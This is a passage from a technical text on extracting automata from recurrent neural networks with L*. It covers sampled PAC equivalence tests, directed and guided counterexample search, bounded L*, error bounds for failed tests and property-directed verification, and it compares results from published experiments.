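More time delayed the start of this decline only to about 11 symbols, and the improvement after the first 50 seconds was negligible. Larger samples cannot fully solve this problem, because the automaton also has to grow. To classify all strings of 2k symbols correctly, it must be in a different state after each of the 2^k first halves. Every two more symbols therefore double the number of states that L* has to find and halve the share of strings that can reveal them.

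## Changing the test so that it finds more

Finding rare errors by enlarging the sample takes a lot of computation. Changing where the test strings come from often takes less, but it can also change what the guarantee covers.

### Starting with known strings

The simplest remedy is to give the program one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects. The program checks every hypothesis against both before it draws any random strings. This rules out automata that accept every string or reject every string.

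For the ten-bit secret in the previous section, only about 17% of plain extractions at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 find both an accepted string in the first test and the missing dead state in the second. If the user supplies an accepted string, L* builds the 11-state automaton without any random draws, and the first random test has about an 87% chance of exposing the missing dead state.

The most useful rejected string is a near miss, such as a wrong bit followed by the whole secret. The 11-state automaton wrongly accepts this string. If the user also supplies it, L* reaches the exact DFA before the first random draw.

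The guarantee holds even when known strings are added to the test, because they only supply counterexamples and the hypothesis must still pass a full test on fresh draws from D. Muškardin's AALpy library lets users add their own test cases to any equivalence test. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) used this feature in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* to add the networks' entire validation sets.

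### Accepted strings and near misses

If accepted strings are rare under D, the test can draw half its strings from the accepted class. This takes little computation if the user has a generator, such as a grammar for the intended language. Without one, the program can draw from D and keep only what the network accepts, but for the ten-bit secret that takes about 1,700 network runs per string. Drawing strings that the hypothesis accepts always takes little computation, but testing them can only reveal strings that it wrongly accepts.

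Sampling from a grammar for the intended language also leaves some strings untested, because the grammar never produces those that the network accepts by mistake, such as the invalid address 25.net in the email experiment.

Mutation helps with such cases. The program picks a known accepted string at random and inserts, deletes or replaces a symbol. Suppose the secret has 20 bits and the current automaton lacks only the dead state. Fewer than one in 150,000 random strings with p = 0.05 reveal the fault. Inserting a random bit at a random place in the secret puts a wrong bit at the front one time in 42, which always gives a counterexample.

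Mutated strings can be independent draws from a distribution, so the PAC proof applies to them. The program should choose an accepted string at random again for each draw, because ten mutations of one randomly chosen string are not independent. The guarantee then covers strings close to the known ones but gives little assurance about accepted strings of a quite different form.

### Testing on a mixture

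A user who cares about several distributions D₁, …, Dₖ can combine them in one test. For each string, the program picks one of the k distributions with equal probability and draws from it. Let eⱼ be the hypothesis's error under Dⱼ. The error under the mixture is the average of these errors, so if it is at most ε,

e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ ≤ kε.

Errors cannot be negative, so each eⱼ is at most kε. This is the earlier transfer rule with c = k, because no string is more than k times as likely under Dⱼ as under the mixture.

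Suppose D₁ produces general strings, D₂ produces near misses, and the user wants an error of at most 1% under each. The mixture test then needs ε = 0.5%, so the first test at δ = 0.05 uses 738 strings. About half of them are near misses. For the 20-bit secret without its dead state, this test finds the fault with a probability of about 99.99%, while a test of 369 general strings would find it with a probability of at most 0.24%.

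Two separate tests at ε = 1% take 369 strings each, so they also use 738 in total. The tests do not have to split δ between them, because the program returns a hypothesis only if it passes both. A hypothesis that is bad under D₂ must therefore pass the test on D₂ to be returned, and the probability of that is at most δ/2 in the first round. Halving δ for each test would raise the total to 878 strings for no benefit.

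Separate tests also make it easy to set a different tolerance for each distribution. Allowing 5% error on near misses reduces the second test to 74 strings. A mixture can do something similar with unequal weights, since the error on near misses is at most ε/s if they make up a share s of the draws.

Drawing half the strings from the accepted class and half from the rejected class is a special case. If each half follows D within its class, the error is at most 2ε on each class and therefore also under D. This matches Kearns and Valiant's definition of learning, which bounds the error on positive and negative examples separately.

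### Separate length bands

The same reasoning applies to length. A user might test lengths 0–20, 21–100 and 101–1,000 separately, with every length in a band equally likely. At ε = 1% and δ = 0.05, the first round takes 3 × 369 = 1,107 strings. A hypothesis that passes has, with the usual confidence, an error of at most 1% in every band and therefore under any mixture of the three, so the user does not need to know in advance how often each band will occur.

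This does not help with strings of more than 1,000 symbols, or with rare symbol patterns at any length. The longest band also accounts for almost 90% of the network's steps. Raising that band's tolerance to 5% cuts its sample from 369 strings to 74.

### Reweighting the results

Importance weighting estimates the error under D from strings drawn from another distribution, Q. Each disagreement w counts as D(w)/Q(w) instead of 1, and the program divides the total by the number of draws. The expected result is

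Σ Q(w) · D(w)/Q(w) = Σ D(w),

where both sums run over the strings on which the hypothesis and the network disagree. This is the error under D, as long as Q can produce all the disagreements that D can.

In the ten-bit secret example, the hypothesis "reject everything" has an error of 0.058%. If Q draws from D half the time and otherwise from D restricted to strings that begin with the secret, about half of all draws are disagreements, each with a weight of about 0.0012. After 400 draws, the standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Plain sampling from D would need about 684,000 draws for the same precision.

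The method fails when a few strings have enormous weights. Suppose Q stops with probability 0.1 before each symbol and D with probability 0.05, as in the earlier example of testing on strings that are too short. The average squared weight, which determines the variance, is

0.025 · Σ (0.95²/0.9)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over all lengths n. Since 0.95²/0.9 is slightly more than 1, the sum is infinite. If an automaton is wrong on all strings of more than 100 symbols, its error under D is 0.56%. With 10,000 draws from Q, 79% of runs see no such string and estimate zero. The other runs see at least one and estimate at least 1.2%.

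A mismatch in symbol probabilities can cause the same problem even when the length is fixed. For strings of 50 symbols drawn uniformly from {a, b}, the average squared weight is about 7 if D chooses a with probability 0.6, but 4.8 million if that probability is 0.8.

If half of the draws in Q come from D itself, no weight can exceed 2. The program must still calculate Q(w), which is awkward for mutated strings because many different edits can produce the same string. Weighting also does not improve the guarantee for a hypothesis that passes, because without any disagreements the estimate is zero whatever the weights are. In that case, only the transfer rule gives a bound.

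### Walks from the states of the hypothesis

A random string of moderate length may rarely reach the deeper states of an automaton. The Random-W method starts from those states instead. For every state of the hypothesis it builds a fixed number of test strings, each with three parts:

- a string that leads to the state;
- a random walk, meaning a sequence of random symbols;
- a string from a characterization set, which is a set of strings that together distinguish every pair of states in the hypothesis.

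The last part matters because a walk may take the network and the hypothesis to states that give the same answer immediately but different answers later.

If the hypothesis starts with a single state, each Random-W test is little more than an ordinary random string, so the method is no better than random sampling at finding the first string that begins with a secret. It becomes useful once a known string or a lucky draw has given the hypothesis more states.

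Random-W is a randomized version of the W-method. The W-method runs every string made of a path to a state, any sequence of up to k + 1 symbols, and a string from the characterization set. If the hypothesis passes all these tests and the minimal DFA for the network's language has at most k more states than the hypothesis, the hypothesis and the network are equivalent. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes the case k = 0, in which the number of tests is polynomial.

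However, the number of tests grows exponentially with k. For the "remainder 29" language and the one-state hypothesis, k must be 29, which requires about 2.1 billion test strings. The user also has to know k, and Muškardin warns that an implementation with bugs can have more states than its specification.

Some test suites leave out symbols that seem unimportant. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) gives the example of a coffee machine with four inputs, two of which never change the state of the current hypothesis. Leaving these two out of the middle part of each test reduces the suite from 112 tests to 12. The smaller suite is complete only under extra assumptions about the machine, so the method combines several suites and runs more tests from those that have already found counterexamples. The gain was limited on small and medium software models,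 but the method learned large industrial models that could not be learned before.

Muškardin notes that hypothesis-guided tests do not directly allow a PAC guarantee, because their distribution changes with the hypothesis. As explained earlier, a change between tests is harmless in itself. If the walks are independent, passing the last test bounds the error under that test's distribution. But the final hypothesis defines that distribution, which may rarely produce the strings the user cares about.

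### Directed search first, random test last

The user can run any directed search before the sampled test and keep the PAC guarantee for D. The proof requires only that the hypothesis is fixed before the program draws the test strings, so earlier counterexamples can come from random walks, mutated strings or the network's hidden states.

The hidden-state search of Weiss and colleagues is a natural candidate for a test that finds more counterexamples. It checks each suspected counterexample on the network, so it never returns a false one. But the automaton and the network may still differ when the search finds nothing more, and Weiss and colleagues leave a guarantee of equivalence to future work. Adding a random test at the end would give a probabilistic version of that guarantee.

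If the random test finds a counterexample, the counterexample goes to L* and the directed search resumes. The second random test uses the share δ/4, the third δ/8, and so on. Hypotheses refuted by the directed search don't add to this count. If the directed search refutes 95 hypotheses and the 96th is the first to face a random test, that test takes 369 strings at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, compared with 6,954 if random tests had refuted all 95.

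The program must not go back to the first share after a failure, because the total risk of a false pass could then exceed δ. Random strings drawn during the directed search do not count towards the final sample.

### Random and directed tests compared on networks

*Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) compared hypothesis-guided tests with random sampling and the search through hidden states. All three methods used L* and differed only in the equivalence test. Muškardin's thesis, the source of the repeated bracket experiment in the previous section, gives the full results.

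For the seven Tomita grammars, the networks had two hidden layers of 50 units each and classified all training and validation strings correctly. The guided method used Random-W. These are the numbers of states in the extracted automata, with the number of counterexamples in brackets:

| Tomita grammar | Search through hidden states | PAC test | Guided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
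| 2 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

The guided test found the most counterexamples on every grammar except the fourth, where all three methods found one. Many of the counterexamples were strings that the network misclassified. The first grammar has a two-state DFA, but an automaton would need at least 46 states to match the network trained on it. A user who based the W-method's k on the intended language would have set it far too low.

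Each method had up to 500 seconds, but they did not test the same number of strings. A PAC test stops once a hypothesis passes, perhaps long before the time limit, so part of the difference may come from more testing rather than better strings. The thesis also shows only one representative run per experiment, without averages.

Muškardin's comparison measures accuracy by the number of states, but a larger automaton can have a larger error under D, as the 11-state automaton for the ten-bit secret did. The comparison does not include error rates, so it shows which test found more counterexamples but not which automaton was closer to the network on typical strings.

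The bracket experiment is better evidence, because it gives the number of strings tested. Random-W found the six counterexamples to the PAC test's automaton after testing 15 to 354 strings for each, 994 in total. The PAC test would need about 170,000 draws on average to produce a single string nested that deep. All six counterexamples had 11 to 18 symbols, within the PAC test's range of 4 to 20, so longer strings don't explain the difference.

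All six strings begin with (( and end with )), which suggests how the method found them. In ((gzbmcjin()weu)), the opening brackets probably led to a known state and the closing ones came from the characterization set. The random walk then only had to produce 13 symbols containing one balanced pair, which happens about 4% of the time.

A second guided test, called "transition-focus", used some knowledge of the language. In a bracket automaton, only brackets change the state, not letters, so the test mostly chose symbols that change the hypothesis's state. It found six counterexamples, each after 1 to 14 strings.

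In a separate run on the third Tomita grammar, both methods reached the intended five-state DFA after two counterexamples. The guided test then needed 1,428 strings to find the network's first mistake, while the PAC test needed 33,929. After that, the guided test never needed more than 124 strings to find another counterexample, because every mistake added states where new walks could start. The PAC test needed 20,143 and 30,111 strings to find its next two counterexamples and then stopped at 46 states.

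These PAC figures cannot come from the settings used for brackets, because those settings stop the third test after 6,685 strings. The run must have used larger samples or counted the strings differently, so the ratio between the two methods is only a rough guide.

More recently, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud compared two directed searches in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*. They tested two ways of dividing up a network's hidden states, on LSTMs and GRUs for 27 regular languages. One fits a support vector machine, a type of classifier, as Weiss and colleagues did. The other places a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting states. Both had a ten-second limit. On the LSTMs, extraction finished within the limit for nine languages with the halfway boundary and for five with the support vector machine.

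With the simple boundary, the automata matched the LSTM on every test string for 25 of the 27 languages. The test set contained all strings up to the maximum training length, which was 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets and 10 for three-letter ones. The search for counterexamples covered the same lengths, so agreement on longer strings is untested. The experiment also had no random-sampling baseline, although two-letter alphabets have only 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols.

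An automaton with a very low error rate can still have many counterexamples that a guided test can find. In the competition for which Muškardin and colleagues used their guided method, one extracted 18-state automaton had an error rate of 0.0002% on a hidden validation set. Sampling from the same distribution would need about 1.5 million strings for a 95% chance of finding an error. A stronger guided test found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a regular language but did not follow it on all strings.

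## When no finite automaton matches the network

The sampled test offers a guarantee only if L* stops, and L* is certain to stop only if the network's language is regular. If the language is not regular, every hypothesis is wrong on some strings, and L* may keep adding states. As Mayr points out, recurrent networks can express more than DFAs can, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every network.

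Fixed precision makes the network's language regular, but this is little help if its DFA has 2^3200 states. A more expressive kind of automaton may not produce a result either. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, the learner is guaranteed to stop only if some tree automaton describes the network's language.

### Bounded L*

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, introduced a version of L* that always stops. The user sets two limits in addition to ε and δ: a maximum number of states and a maximum length for membership queries. Mayr describes the procedure in detail:

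1. Fill the table with the network's answers and extend it until L* can read off a hypothesis. If this requires a query longer than the limit, stop and return the previous hypothesis.
2. Build the new hypothesis and run the sampled test on it.
3. If the hypothesis passes, return it.
4. If it fails and has more states than the limit allows, return it anyway.
5. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the table and go back to step 1.

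An automaton returned at step 3 has the usual PAC guarantee. One returned at step 1 or step 4 has failed its last test. It can also have more states than the limit, because the program checks the size only after building the hypothesis, and one counterexample can add several states at once.

If the program reaches its query or time limit before forming its first hypothesis, it has no automaton to return. In *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Active Regular Inference Algorithms*, Garat, da Silva and Iturbide (2024) therefore build an automaton from the unfinished table. Their program sends any transition that the table does not yet determine to a rejecting state with no way out. They also save the table so that a later run can continue from it.

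They tried this on a DFA with 50,000 states, in runs of five minutes each. After one run, the automaton from the unfinished table was more than 82% accurate, which ordinary L* reached only after two runs. After two runs, it was slightly less accurate than the one from ordinary L*, despite having more states. After three runs, it reached 88%, which ordinary L* did not reach in the experiment.

A program can also decline to report a failed automaton as its result. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025), which extracts automata that can store and compare data values, classifies a run as "inconclusive" if it has not reached a verdict after ten rounds.

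### What a failed test still shows

A good automaton can easily fail the test, because a single disagreement with the network is enough. At ε = δ = 0.05, the first test uses 74 strings and the tenth uses 199, so an automaton with an error of 2% fails the first with probability 78% and the tenth with probability 98%.

The number of disagreements is more informative than the fact that the test failed. To count them, the program has to run the whole sample instead of stopping at the first disagreement. If it finds k disagreements in r draws, we can ask how likely it would be to find so few if the error p were greater than ε.

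If at most k draws disagree, at least r − k draws agree. There are C(r, k) ways to choose r − k draws from the sample, where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. The draws in any one such group all agree with probability (1 − p)^(r−k). Adding this up over all the groups gives

P(at most k disagreements) ≤ C(r, k) · (1 − ε)^(r−k) ≤ C(r, k) · e^(−ε(r−k)).

With k = 0, this is the calculation behind the original guarantee. Mayr obtains the same expression for exactly k disagreements and uses it in two ways. If the user keeps ε, the right-hand side gives the confidence parameter that the failed test supports:

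δ* = C(r, k) · e^(−ε(r−k)).

If the user keeps δ, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives an upper bound on the error:

ε* = (ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k).

For one disagreement in 74 draws and δ = 0.05, ε* is (4.30 + 3.00)/73, or 0.10. At ε = 0.05, δ* is 1.9, which is useless because a probability is never greater than 1.

These formulas are simple but loose. The exact binomial bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p at which the probability of at most k disagreements equals δ. For one disagreement in 74 draws, it solves

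(1 − p)⁷⁴ + 74p(1 − p)⁷³ = 0.05,

which gives p = 0.0625. The exact counterpart of δ* is 0.11 instead of 1.9. The gap between the two bounds widens as the number of disagreements grows:

| Strings | Disagreements | ε* at δ = 0.05 | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 1 | 10.0% | 6.25% |
| 199 | 1 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 199 | 5 | 12.7% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 17.5% | 4.3% |

Mayr notes that ε* approaches zero as the sample grows, provided k stays the same. But for an automaton with a fixed error, k grows in proportion to the sample. If 4% of draws disagree, ε* stays near 17.5% however many strings the program draws, while the exact bound approaches 4%. This is because the simple formula includes the probability of the agreements but leaves out the probability of the disagreements. Standard statistics software can calculate the exact bound, so there is little reason to use ε*.

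A user could also decide in advance to accept a hypothesis with up to k disagreements. Allowing one disagreement increases the first test from 74 strings to 179 by the simple formula, although 110 are enough by the exact calculation. With 110 strings, an automaton with an error of 1% passes 70% of the time instead of 48%. Mayr considers this variant but keeps the usual test, because the variant gives the same guarantee and still cannot ensure that L* stops.

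### Whether the stopping round matters

Each of these bounds has a 5% risk of being too low if the user fixes the test in advance. A run of bounded L* may include many tests, but the user reports only the bound from the last one. Whether the user needs a smaller δ depends on why the run stopped.

With a limit on states, the program can check the size of the hypothesis before it draws the test strings. If the hypothesis is too large, this test will be the last one, whatever its result. Because this is a single test of a fixed hypothesis, the bound holds at δ without correction.

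With a limit on query length, whether the run stops can depend on the counterexample the test has just found, since a long counterexample leads to long queries. The sample then influences which test is last. It is a more serious problem if a user watches the bounds and stops at a favourable one, because the risk of error then accumulates over the bounds, as it does over repeated tests.

As in Angluin's test, the user can allow the i-th test a failure probability of δ/2ⁱ. All the bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the reason for stopping. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) prove a similar guarantee in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They take the largest bound over all the rounds that the limit allows, and present this as an improvement on the earlier analysis, which covered only the automaton from one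 run.

The correction has a noticeable cost. For one disagreement in the tenth test, ε* rises from 4.2% to 7.7%, and the exact bound from 2.4% to 6.1%. With the usual sample sizes rᵢ, the corrected formula is approximately

(rᵢε + ln C(rᵢ, k)) / (rᵢ − k).

This is greater than ε whenever k is at least 1, so by this formula a failed test can never confirm the tolerance the user asked for.

Stopping first and measuring afterwards is simpler. The automaton no longer changes once the run ends, so the user can draw a new sample of any fixed size. If the automaton and the network disagree on 60 of 2,000 new strings, the exact binomial upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 3.7% with 95% confidence, regardless of why the run ended. This also works for an automaton that was built from an unfinished table and never went through an equivalence test.

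### Mayr's experiments

Mayr applied bounded L* to five LSTMs. The first experiment used various values of ε and δ, and the others used ε = δ = 0.05. The second column gives the share of test strings on which each network disagreed with its intended language.

| Intended language | Network's disagreement | Limits | Automata returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings ending in a, and λ | 0% | Not reached | One, with 2 states |
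| A DFA from earlier research | 43.0% | 10 states | Six, with 11 to 13 states |
| The same DFA, with a new network | 33.5% | Queries of 12 symbols | Eleven, with 4 to 27 states |
| Alternating bit protocol | 24.7% | Queries of 5 symbols | Two, with 2 and 4 states |
| Shopping site | 0.00625% | 10 states, queries of 16 symbols | Six, with 3 to 13 states |

All 100 runs in the first experiment recovered the intended language. This is weak evidence for the sampled test, because L* needs no random strings here. Its first hypothesis, built from the network's answers for λ, a, b, ba and bb, is already the correct two-state DFA.

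In the second experiment, all 20 runs reached the limit, yet the measured errors of their automata relative to the network were below the 5% tolerance. In each run, the last automaton was the most accurate.

All 20 runs in the third experiment also reached the limit, but their measured errors were above 5%. The automata also varied much more in size. One possible reason is the limit on query length. L* adds the whole counterexample and its extensions to the table, so a counterexample close to the limit can end a run early. However, the experiments used different networks, so we cannot separate the effect of the limit from that of the network.

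The fourth network learned a protocol that numbers messages alternately 0 and 1 to detect lost or repeated ones. All runs that returned the two-state automaton had reached the limit, while nearly all runs that returned the four-state automaton had passed the test. The method could therefore find a good automaton, but some runs stopped before finding it.

Across the experiments, measured errors were generally no larger than ε*. Given how loose ε* is, this is not a demanding check.

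The fifth network had to recognize valid sequences of actions on a shopping site, such as opening a session, adding a product to the cart and buying it. It misclassified one of 16,000 test strings. Mayr still found that it accepted a sequence in which the user adds a product, empties the cart and then buys. The site's rules forbid buying from an empty cart.

Most of the extracted automata correctly rejected this sequence, so a user can find the mistake only by comparing them with the network. Zuurmond suggests using such disagreements to search for errors in a network. The user still has to decide which of the two is right, since the error may be in the automaton.

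**Variation between runs.** The same network can produce different automata because the random samples differ. Mayr gives two other possible reasons. The network's language may not match any DFA, and the choice of counterexample affects what L* learns next. Diego Zuluaga and Kevin Chacón tried other rules for choosing among the counterexamples in a sample but found none that worked better than taking the shortest.

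A user can run the extraction several times and compare the resulting automata on one new sample. The lowest error on that sample may be partly luck, so the user needs either a second new sample to estimate the chosen automaton's error or an exact bound from the first sample, computed at δ/20 if there are 20 candidates.

### How a non-regular language can pass

A finite automaton that approximates a non-regular language may classify the short strings correctly and reject all longer ones. Its error is small if the network accepts few of the longer strings that D produces.

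Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on a bracket language over the symbols `(`, `)` and `c`. Each string in the language is a series of blocks. A block is either a single `c` or some number of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing brackets, with or without a `c` in the middle. As with balanced parentheses, no DFA recognizes this language at every nesting depth. The network classified all 50,000 validation strings correctly.

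All 25 extraction runs ended with an automaton that passed the test, even at ε = 0.005%, and the slowest took 42 seconds. At δ = 0.5%, the last test used an average of 1,899 strings with ε = 0.5% and 203,007 with ε = 0.005%. By the sample-size formula, these averages correspond to about the sixth and seventh tests, so making the tolerance a hundred times stricter led to only about one more hypothesis.

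Counting the strings shows how this is possible. There is exactly one block of each length, such as c, (c) and (()). Each string in the language corresponds to one way of dividing its length into blocks, so 2^(n−1) of the 3^n strings of length n belong to the language. If the test chooses lengths uniformly from 0 to 20 and symbols uniformly, about 4.8% of the sampled strings belong to the language, and few of these contain deep nesting.

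| Levels of brackets handled | States needed | Error if the automaton rejects all deeper strings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.34% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.039% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.0043% |

Each further level adds only two states and divides the error by about nine. A nine-state automaton meets the strictest ε in the experiment, although it is wrong on infinitely many strings.

Other non-regular languages need more states. For the language of strings with more a's than b's, an automaton can track the difference between the two counts up to a fixed limit. If the program stops before each symbol with probability 0.05, about 90 states are enough for an error below 1%, because they can classify all strings of up to 89 symbols correctly. Palindromes need far more states, but L* still stopped on them because long palindromes are so rare.

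For some languages, no automaton of practical size matches the network closely. An example is a network that accepts a 50-bit string if the number of positions at which both halves have a 1 is odd. An automaton with 100 states can distinguish at most 100 groups of first halves, but the first half has 2²⁵ possible values. By a standard bound (Lindsey's lemma), the automaton agrees with the network on at most 50.1% of random 50-bit strings. With a million states, it still agrees on at most 59%.

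The result always depends on D, since any fixed D makes sufficiently long strings rare. Sin'ya (2020), in *Asymptotic Approximation by Regular Languages*, studies whether a sequence of regular languages can come arbitrarily close to a given language in the limit, without relying on long strings being rare. This is possible for several context-free languages, but not for one simple deterministic context-free language.

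Extraction may not produce an automaton that passes the test, even when the network was trained on a regular language. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on sequences from a small automaton for a car's cruise control. The LSTM classified 99.91% of 16,000 test strings correctly. At ε = δ = 1%, four of five extraction runs exceeded the state limit and the fifth ran out of time. The average bound on the error was 7.3%. At ε = 0.1%, the average bound was 22.7%, and at ε = 0.01% every run reached the time limit of 200 seconds.

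The network disagreed with the original cruise-control automaton on only 0.09% of the test strings, so that automaton would have met the criterion at ε = 1% if the sampled strings resembled the test strings. L* still failed to return a suitable automaton. It searches for an automaton that reproduces every answer in its table, including the network's mistakes, rather than for the simplest good approximation, and each mistake can add states.

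For a network trained on a language with two kinds of brackets, the bound also rose as the tolerance became stricter. It averaged 0.6% at ε = 0.5%, 4.4% at ε = 0.05% and 16.2% at ε = 0.005%. A stricter test is harder to pass, and the formula gives a very loose bound for a run that fails with many disagreements, so the larger averages do not show that the automata were getting worse.

In another case, Mayr and colleagues trained a network to recognize human DNA sequences that contain a TATA box, a short pattern that helps mark where a gene's transcription starts. They trained it on 16,455 sequences of 50 letters each. Every attempt to extract an automaton from the network ran out of time.

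### What such an automaton explains

An automaton that passes the test predicts the network's answers on typical strings from D, but its diagram also contains rules for strings that the test rarely draws. For example, the nine-state bracket automaton handles only three levels of nesting, so it rejects ((((c)))). That limit may come entirely from D and ε rather than from the network, which the user can check by running the network on this string.

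Repeating the extraction with a smaller ε can also help. If a small DFA matches the network and the earlier run found it, the automaton stays the same. For the bracket language, the automaton gains two states for each additional level, and a reader may recognize the rule even though no single automaton can express it.

The extracted automaton can also grow because the network failed to learn the intended rule. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2024) report networks that looked nearly perfect but yielded large, complex automata, even though a short DFA describes the intended language. The counterexamples help to distinguish the two causes. Strings that each add one more level of brackets suggest a rule with no upper limit on nesting, while strings with no obvious pattern suggest scattered mistakes.

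A large automaton may be accurate and still explain little to a reader. In the noise experiments by Ye and colleagues, the extracted automata had on average about twice as many states as the originals. To get smaller ones, they saved every tenth hypothesis and returned the smallest saved automaton that was very close to the final one under D.

This reduced the number of states by about a third, with little change in accuracy, when extraction had removed much of the noise. When the noise was too strong for extraction to do so, the reduction was not significant.

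## Checking a property of the network by sampling

A user may only want to know whether the network ever accepts something it should reject, such as a purchase from an empty cart, without needing an automaton for the whole network. They can check this approximately by testing the network on random strings, with or without L*.

### A one-sided question

Suppose the user writes the rule as a DFA that accepts every permitted string. The task is to check whether this DFA accepts every string the network accepts. In *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes valid XML documents, which consist of nested pairs of opening and closing tags. No DFA can accept exactly the valid documents, but a DFA can check that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after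 it.

A violation is a string that the network accepts but the rule forbids. The error is the probability that a string drawn from D is a violation. This error is one-sided because it ignores strings that the network wrongly rejects, so a network that rejects everything satisfies every rule of this kind. To look for wrongly rejected strings, the user can reverse the network's answers and run the same check with a DFA that forbids the strings the network must accept.

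If the network accepts few strings from D, a small error can allow a large fraction of the accepted strings to violate the property, as with any rare class of strings. The bracket language from the previous section makes up about 4.8% of the test strings, so ε = 0.5% would allow about a tenth of the accepted strings to violate the property.

### Testing the network directly

The simplest procedure draws random strings and runs the network on each. If the network accepts a string that the rule forbids, the procedure returns that string as a violation. If it finds no violation in a sample of fixed size, it reports that the rule holds.

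Khmelnitsky and colleagues call this statistical model checking. The term usually refers to estimating probabilities in systems that behave randomly, as in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024). Here the network and the rule are deterministic, and only the choice of strings is random.

The published algorithm takes its sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, which Budde and colleagues call the Okamoto bound in this setting. In k independent draws, the observed share of violations exceeds the true share by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²). The same bound holds for falling short by ε or more. Allowing each of these errors a probability of δ/2 gives

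k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This sample is large enough to measure any violation rate to within ε, even a rate near 50%. But the procedure stops at the first violation, so it doesn't need to measure the rate. Like a single sampled equivalence test, it needs only ln(1/δ)/ε strings.

| Sample size | ε = δ = 1% | ε = δ = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| One test that must find no violation | 461 | 15,202 |
| First test in Angluin's schedule | 530 | 16,589 |
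| Hoeffding's inequality | 26,492 | about 16.6 million |

The Hoeffding sample is 1/(2ε) times as large as Angluin's first test. If 26,492 strings contain no violation, the user can conclude with 99% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.017%, a tighter limit than the 1% the formula gives. Budde and colleagues describe the Hoeffding bound as sound but inefficient. They recommend the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which needs fewer samples when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

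The 2020 preprint by Khmelnitsky and colleagues gives the sample size as ln(2/ε)/(2δ²), which appears to swap ε and δ. The conference version has the correct formula. The journal version, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022), has the correct formula in the algorithm but still has the swapped one in the proof.

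The mistake does not affect the reported experiments, which set ε and δ to the same value. But if a user chose ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the swapped formula would give about 1,520 strings, and a network with a violation rate of 0.1% would pass 22% of the time instead of at most 5%.

### Extracting an automaton first

A second procedure extracts a DFA from the network and compares it with the rule. A program can make this comparison exactly because both are DFAs.

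If the extracted DFA passed its sampled test and obeys the rule, violations have a probability of at most ε, with the usual confidence, because every violation is a string that the network accepts and the DFA rejects, and so counts towards the DFA's error.

If the DFA breaks the rule, the user learns less, because an extraction error may have made the DFA accept a forbidden string that the network rejects. Mayr and colleagues met this problem with the cruise-control network from the previous section. Their rule allowed a braking event only after an acceleration event, with no other braking in between.

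At ε = δ = 1%, three of the four automata that Mayr and colleagues extracted broke this rule. The network rejected every forbidden string that the comparison produced. The researchers then drew two million random strings for each of these automata and found no forbidden string that both the automaton and the network accepted.

### Interleaving learning and checking

Khmelnitsky and colleagues check the rule during the extraction instead of after it. They call this property-directed verification:

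1. Run L* until it proposes a hypothesis.
2. Compare the hypothesis with the rule exactly.
3. If the hypothesis accepts a forbidden string, run the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, return it as a violation. Otherwise, give it to L* as a counterexample and go back to step 1.
4. If the hypothesis obeys the rule, draw random strings and look for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If there is one, give it to L* and go back to step 1. Otherwise, report that the rule holds.

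The test in step 4 is also one-sided. It ignores strings that the hypothesis accepts and the network rejects, since they cannot be violations. The final hypothesis can therefore describe the network poorly, even though the result about the rule is sound.

An example shows how this can find a violation that random strings would almost always miss. Suppose the network accepts strings over {a, b} with an even number of a's, and the rule forbids 20 b's in a row. After querying the network on λ, a, b, aa and ab, L* proposes the correct two-state DFA. Comparing this DFA with the rule produces a string of 20 b's, and a sixth query to the network confirms the violation. If the sampler stops before each symbol with probability 0.05, fewer than four random strings in a million contain 20 b's in a row. A test of 530 strings would include one at most 0.2% of the time.

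The idea comes from black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed for software in 1999. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested it on 77 models of real protocol implementations and controllers. Where the full model could be learned, checking every hypothesis found violations with 3.4% of the queries that checking only the final model needed. They also checked the answer to every query against the rule, so the program reports a violation as soon as one appears. This extra check would also work for a neural network, but they did not test any networks.

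### The three procedures compared

Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states over five symbols and trained an LSTM on each until it classified more than 95% of its training strings correctly. They made 138 rules by turning some rejecting states of the original DFAs into accepting ones. Each rule permits every string in the intended language, so every violation is a mistake by the network. They set ε = δ = 0.05% and limited each run to ten minutes.

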